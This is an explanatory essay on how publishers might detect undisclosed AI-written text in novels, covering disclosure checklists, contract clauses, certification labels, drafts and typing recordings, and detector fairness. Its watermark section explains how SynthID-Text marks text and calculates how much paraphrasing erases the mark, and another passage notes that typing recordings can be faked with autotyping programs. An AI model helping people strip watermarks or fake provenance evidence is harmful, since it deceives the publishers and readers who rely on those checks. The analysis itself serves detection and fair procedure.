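An editor who buys books from Amazon's charts can't expect a book's page to warn of AI text. *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*, by Foster, explains that Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, has required authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations since late 2023, but not work that is merely AI-assisted. Authors make this declaration to Amazon, and none of the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed any AI text. Entangled Text reports that the romance novelist Coral Hart, who writes under 21 pen names, told The Guardian she had produced 370 novels with AI since 2025. She also said that authors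 who use AI shouldn't disclose it, which conflicts with Amazon's rules.

Scholars seem almost as reluctant to disclose AI use. In the Oxford University Press survey, only about one in six of the authors who had used AI had fully disclosed it. *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, cites a study of 200 randomly chosen articles that found only two declarations, though nobody knows how many of the other 198 authors had anything to declare. *Back to Basics* (2026), on the same blog, argues that authors will keep hiding AI use while they believe that admitting it counts against them, and that publishers should say plainly that AI use is not grounds for rejection. Trade publishers have legal reasons to refuse AI-generated prose, but they could offer that assurance for research and outlining.

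Publishers could ask authors more detailed questions about how they used AI. In *How to avoid AI disasters like "Shy Girl"*, the ghostwriter Josh Bernoff proposes a checklist of uses, such as brainstorming, tidying up citations and generating titles. Only one item, generating text intended for publication, would disqualify a manuscript. Bernoff also wants authors to mark any passages taken largely from a chatbot. An author who used AI only for research could then say so without seeming to admit that it wrote the text. Bernoff would still run every manuscript through a detector, because some authors will lie on the checklist.

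Jerry Falade's case suggests that such a checklist could prevent confusion about what an author has disclosed. SmarterArticles reports that he acknowledged running an open-source model on his own computer for research, including questions about the chemistry of disposing of a body. His agents had assured publishers that he hadn't used AI as a resource in the writing process, which may or may not cover that research. If he had filled in a checklist before the auction, both sides would at least have a record of what he said.

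By Ballard's account, she didn't know at the time that the acquaintance who edited *Shy Girl* had used AI. If that is true, she could honestly have answered no to a question about AI use. Wildfire would have done better to ask who else had worked on the text and what software they had used, because a truthful answer would have led the publisher to the acquaintance.

### Putting the answer in a contract

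A contract can make the author's answer a binding promise, with a penalty for breaking it. In April 2026 the Authors Guild updated its model clauses, which authors and publishers can copy into their agreements. One clause requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text and to include no more than a minimal amount. Kill Zone Blog (2026) quotes the draft wording, which offers a choice of limits, either "a de minimis" amount (a legal term for too little to matter) or 5%.

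In an 80,000-word novel, 5% would be 4,000 words, about the length of a chapter. A fixed limit is clearer than "de minimis", but it is hard to enforce against an author who hides AI text, because the publisher has to establish which sentences a model wrote. The publisher would probably use a detector, whose score may count windows of text rather than words and may include text that AI only edited.

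Austrian publishers have also chosen disclosure. They rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to declare AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

American publishers can also ask authors about AI use when registering a book's copyright. The Authors Guild warned in May that knowingly leaving AI-generated content out of a registration application can be fraud on the US Copyright Office. An author who was vague on a submission form may be more careful with a statement that the publisher will send to that office.

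The Guild's model clauses would have only partly addressed the *Shy Girl* case. The limit on AI-generated text would have applied to the finished manuscript, no matter who added the text, giving Hachette a clear reason to end the agreement. Another clause bars publishers from using AI to edit a book beyond basic spelling and grammar checks, but it would not have covered the acquaintance, who worked for Ballard on an edition published before Hachette's. A publisher that buys a self-published book could address this by asking the author to name everyone who edited it and get a signed statement from each.

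### Human Authored labels

Writers' organisations offer labels that let authors make the same promise to readers. The Authors Guild started its Human Authored scheme, initially for members only, in January 2025, a month before Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* (2026) reports that non-members can now use it for $10 a title and that publishers can buy certifications in batches. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified about 5,000 titles.

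The schemes allow some AI use. The Writers' Union of Canada, which opened the label to its almost 3,000 members in November, permits assistive uses such as research and outlining. The Society of Authors doesn't allow its logo on prose that AI substantially shaped, which appears to include human drafts heavily edited by AI. If Ballard's account is right, *Shy Girl* should not have qualified.

Bartz points out in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* that many certification programmes run on the honour system. She gives *Shy Girl* as an example of a book whose author could in theory have added a badge. According to Literary Hub, the Guild's applicants submit their work for "third party verification". An outside company can readily confirm who an applicant is, but it would have the same difficulty as a publisher in confirming who wrote the sentences.

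The Guild's seal is a trademark, and authors sign a licensing agreement to use it, so the Guild could withdraw it from a dishonest author or sue. But it would first have to discover the lie. The added risk of losing a $10 certificate is also unlikely to deter an author who is already willing to risk a publishing contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Friedman, in *IMHO Writing Publishing Awards Have Difficult Decisions to Make Regarding AI*, identifies the same weakness in prizes that ban AI. Organisers rarely check entries with detection software, and she expects writers who see no enforcement to use AI if it suits them. The organisers may then reward the work they meant to exclude. A publisher that skipped its own checks because a book had a Human Authored label could make the same mistake.

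### What drafts can show

Process evidence means the drafts, notes, timestamps and recordings that show how a book was written. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens offered 11 drafts and a notebook, and her agent still dropped her. Friedman thinks such material proves little, even when it is genuine.

Friedman asks readers to imagine a writer who is stuck on a novel. The writer gives the chatbot Claude all the notes and unfinished chapters, then asks it to fix a plot hole in chapter 4, develop a better ending and improve the pacing. The notes and early drafts are real, and the chatbot gives better results because of them. An author who wrote every word could show a publisher very similar notes and drafts. Friedman therefore advises writers not to create a paper trail they wouldn't otherwise have.

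Her argument is strong against an agent who only counts the drafts, but weaker if somebody reads them alongside a detector's report. An editor can take a flagged passage, find the first draft that contains it and follow it through the later ones. If the passage began as a few clumsy lines and grew over several months, that favours the author. If 1,500 polished words appeared overnight and hardly changed afterwards, the editor has a reason to ask where they came from. There may be an innocent explanation, since some novelists write scenes by hand or in a separate file.

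An author's drafts are weaker evidence of human writing if someone who used AI could easily produce similar ones. Suppose that after a scan an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that AI wrote the flagged chapters, and that 80% of honest authors could supply drafts in which those chapters develop gradually. If only 20% of authors who had generated the chapters could do so, convincing drafts would lower the chance of AI authorship to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. If 60% of them could, it would fall only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. Nobody has measured these shares. Friedman in effect believes that the share of AI users who could supply convincing drafts is high and will rise as more writers revise with chatbots.

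Dates can make drafts much stronger evidence. A passage that existed before ChatGPT's release almost certainly came from a person. People can change the date on a file, but a copy emailed to a friend at the time is harder to fake because the friend and the email company also have records. Falade's dated WhatsApp messages have the same advantage. They may show that he was developing the story on a certain day, but a message about the plot doesn't show who later wrote the sentences.

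Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, is more optimistic than Friedman about keeping records. In *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026), he recommends an "audit trail", which he argues also protects people who use AI honestly. That makes sense when the dispute is about how much AI did, since a saved conversation can show that a chatbot answered questions about forensic chemistry but wrote no scenes.

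Records can also count against the author, as when Thélyson Orélien's publisher discovered traces of AI in his files. Drafts deserve some weight as evidence because they can hurt an author's case as well as help it.

Drafts would have been unusually informative about *Shy Girl*, because they could have been used to test Ballard's account. If the acquaintance introduced the AI text, the manuscript Ballard handed over should contain little of it. The same version of Pangram could be run on the novel from before and after the edit. A low score before and a high one after would support her account, provided the earlier file was authentic. High scores for both would mean the edit couldn't explain most of the flagged text. Wildfire could have asked for the earlier manuscript in 2025, when readers were already voicing suspicions.

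### Recording the writing as it happens

Several companies now sell software that collects evidence of the writing process as the author works. WIRED described five such products in November 2026: Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. According to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of the WIRED report, these tools variously record typing, save a document's revision history or create a digital fingerprint of the text.

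The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different code. If an author registers the code with a timestamp, anyone given the file later can confirm that it existed in exactly that form by that date, and the author can keep the text private until then. But an author can register a chapter written by a chatbot the same way. ObraVera's developer acknowledges that its technology can show when a text was registered and who submitted it, but can't independently confirm whether AI generated it.

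Authors can still fake a recording of their typing, though this seems harder. Max Spero of Pangram, who sells a competing way to check authorship, told WIRED that they can copy out AI text by hand or use a program that types it for them. Retyping an 80,000-word novel at 40 words a minute would take about 33 hours, which isn't much work for an author hoping for a large advance.

Typing out a copied text without pauses or corrections might look suspicious, because novelists normally stop, delete and go back. But an author or an automatic typing program could add hesitations. Honest authors' recordings also have gaps. WIRED noted that writers move between documents and record ideas on their phones, which a single program can't easily capture. A strict reviewer might therefore distrust an honest novelist with messy habits more than a careful cheat.

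Mary Rasenberger, the Authors Guild's chief executive, told WIRED that requiring authors to prove they are human is an unreasonable burden, and that the Guild doesn't support making these tools compulsory. Friedman doubted that publishers and agents would widely accept a system that requires extra money or time. She said that even a common standard would be open to forgery.

A voluntary recording of the writing process could still help an author who expects to be suspected of using AI. Andrea Bartz's novel *Delete Your Account*, due in 2027, includes invented chatbot conversations and marketing copy in which she imitates a language model. She told WIRED that she worries someone will label those passages as AI. A detector might well flag a good imitation, and a recording of her working on the passages would give an editor some evidence that she wrote them herself.

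If Ballard had used software to record her writing, it would not have captured anything the acquaintance did on another computer. It might have shown that she typed a complete novel before the edit. That would have supported her account, but it would not have shown Hachette what was in the edited file.

### Watermarks

The methods so far all depend on the author's cooperation, whereas a watermark depends on the company that makes the language model. The company's software slightly biases the model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that readers can't notice but someone with a secret key can find. The best-known example is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2024 and had already built into its Gemini chatbot.

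SynthID-Text chooses each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) through a tournament. In a simplified version with one round, the software combines the secret key with the previous four words to give every possible next word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. It then draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities. If their numbers differ, the software picks the one with the 1, and if they tie, it picks one at random. The real system runs many rounds, each with its own set of 0s and 1s.

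Somebody with the key can check a text by recalculating the numbers and counting the 1s. In human writing, about half the words have a 1. When the model draws two different candidates, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. When the next word is so predictable that both candidates are the same, the software can't affect the choice, and the rate stays at one half. If the candidates are the same half the time, the overall rate is 62.5%, so a 250-word passage would contain about 156 ones, compared with about 125 in human writing.

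Rewriting weakens the pattern quickly. Because each word's number depends on the four words before it, changing one word also spoils the count for the next four. If an author changes a fraction q of the words at random, the share that still carries the watermark is:

(1 − q)⁵

The table applies this to the simplified version. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the expected number of 1s is above the human average. A result of 4 would come up by chance in about one human text in 30,000.

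| Words changed | Words still carrying the watermark | 250-word passage | 80,000-word novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.0 | 71 |
| 10% | 59% | 2.3 | 42 |
| 20% | 33% | 1.3 | 23 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1 | 2.2 |

An author who changed a fifth of the words would hide the watermark on almost any single page, but it would remain obvious across the whole novel. Changing half the words would make detection doubtful even across the whole novel. A paraphrasing tool that doesn't add its own watermark could make that many changes in minutes.

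Watermarks have a great advantage over Pangram because the secret key has nothing to do with how people write. An author with an unusual style is therefore no more likely to get a false positive than anyone else, and a publisher could calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it from samples of human writing.

But a publisher can find a watermark only if the model's maker added one and provides a way to check for it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. OpenAI said in August 2024, six months before Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, that it had developed a text watermark for ChatGPT but had not released it. Nobody has publicly established which model the acquaintance used. If it was ChatGPT, the text probably had no watermark. If it was Gemini, a check might have found one, unless later edits had removed too much of it. A missing watermark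 doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because text from a model that doesn't use watermarks won't have one either.

### What the Authors Guild asks of publishers

These methods don't settle how a publisher should treat an author it suspects. In autumn 2026 the Authors Guild issued guidance on this, *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, which covers the use of detectors and undisclosed AI text. It begins with authors' fear that editors, readers or imperfect software will wrongly accuse them. The Guild asks authors to be transparent about using AI, and the guidance also sets out principles for how open publishers should be about their own use of AI and detectors.

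In May, the Authors Guild promised further recommendations and said that publishers should never rely exclusively on a detector, and should never cancel a contract or withdraw a book because of accusations or a detector's result alone. It called cancelling or withdrawing on those grounds a material breach of contract, which is a breach serious enough to give the author a legal claim. The Guild represents authors, and a court might disagree if a contract gave the publisher wide freedom to reject a manuscript.

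The Guild also wanted publishers to disclose their methods and track their tools' accuracy. In its own small test, it ran ten of its articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors. Pangram rated all ten 0% AI, and Originality never went above 1%, but Sidekicker's scores ranged from 71% to 100%. So an author who hears only that "a detector" flagged the book can't tell which kind of tool the publisher used.

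The Guild asked for a process that gives authors "a fair and full opportunity to defend themselves". For that, an author would need to see the flagged passages as well as the overall score. Falade says a journalist put his manuscript through detection software without his consent. According to SmarterArticles, the resulting report counted 18 "not X, but Y" constructions and 46 em dashes. An author who can read such a report can point out that 46 em dashes in an 80,000-word novel would be about one every 1,700 words, which is weak evidence of AI use.

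The Authors Guild's clearest statement on consent is in its guidance on consumer AI systems, which called on publishers to make sure that authors give written permission before anyone uploads their work "into any AI". Its main worry was that AI companies would train their models on the manuscripts. Taken literally, the rule would also cover Pangram, which is itself an AI system. Friedman wrote in 2025 that the detection software literary agents were considering didn't train on uploaded manuscripts. That answers the worry about training, but an author may also object to how people will use the score.

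Writers made a similar complaint about the newsletter platform Substack, which added Pangram in the summer of 2026. In *The detection wars* (Lynch, 2026), Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, says Substack neither consulted its writers nor gave them a meaningful way to opt out. She asks what exactly the score measures and why the platform takes no responsibility for how readers use it. A publisher should be able to answer both questions before it scans anything.

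Academic journals have faced the same problem. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) covers a forum held by the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, where editors were unsure how to handle suspected AI use that an author hadn't declared. It would be sensible to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A book publisher might call the author about one flagged page, but consider cancelling a novel if nearly every chapter is flagged and the author can't explain the flags or produce a single draft.

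A fair procedure starts only after somebody suspects AI use, so it would not have detected *Shy Girl*. But readers had raised suspicions by May 2025. Hachette could have scanned the book then, shown Ballard the flagged chapters, and asked for the acquaintance's name and the manuscript from before the edit. It might still have dropped the novel, but it would have done so before printing it and could have explained why.

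The Guild addressed its guidance to publishers, but agents made the decisive move in both the Falade and Mertens cases. A rule about when publishers may cancel contracts doesn't protect an author whose agent withdraws the book before a publisher has signed one.
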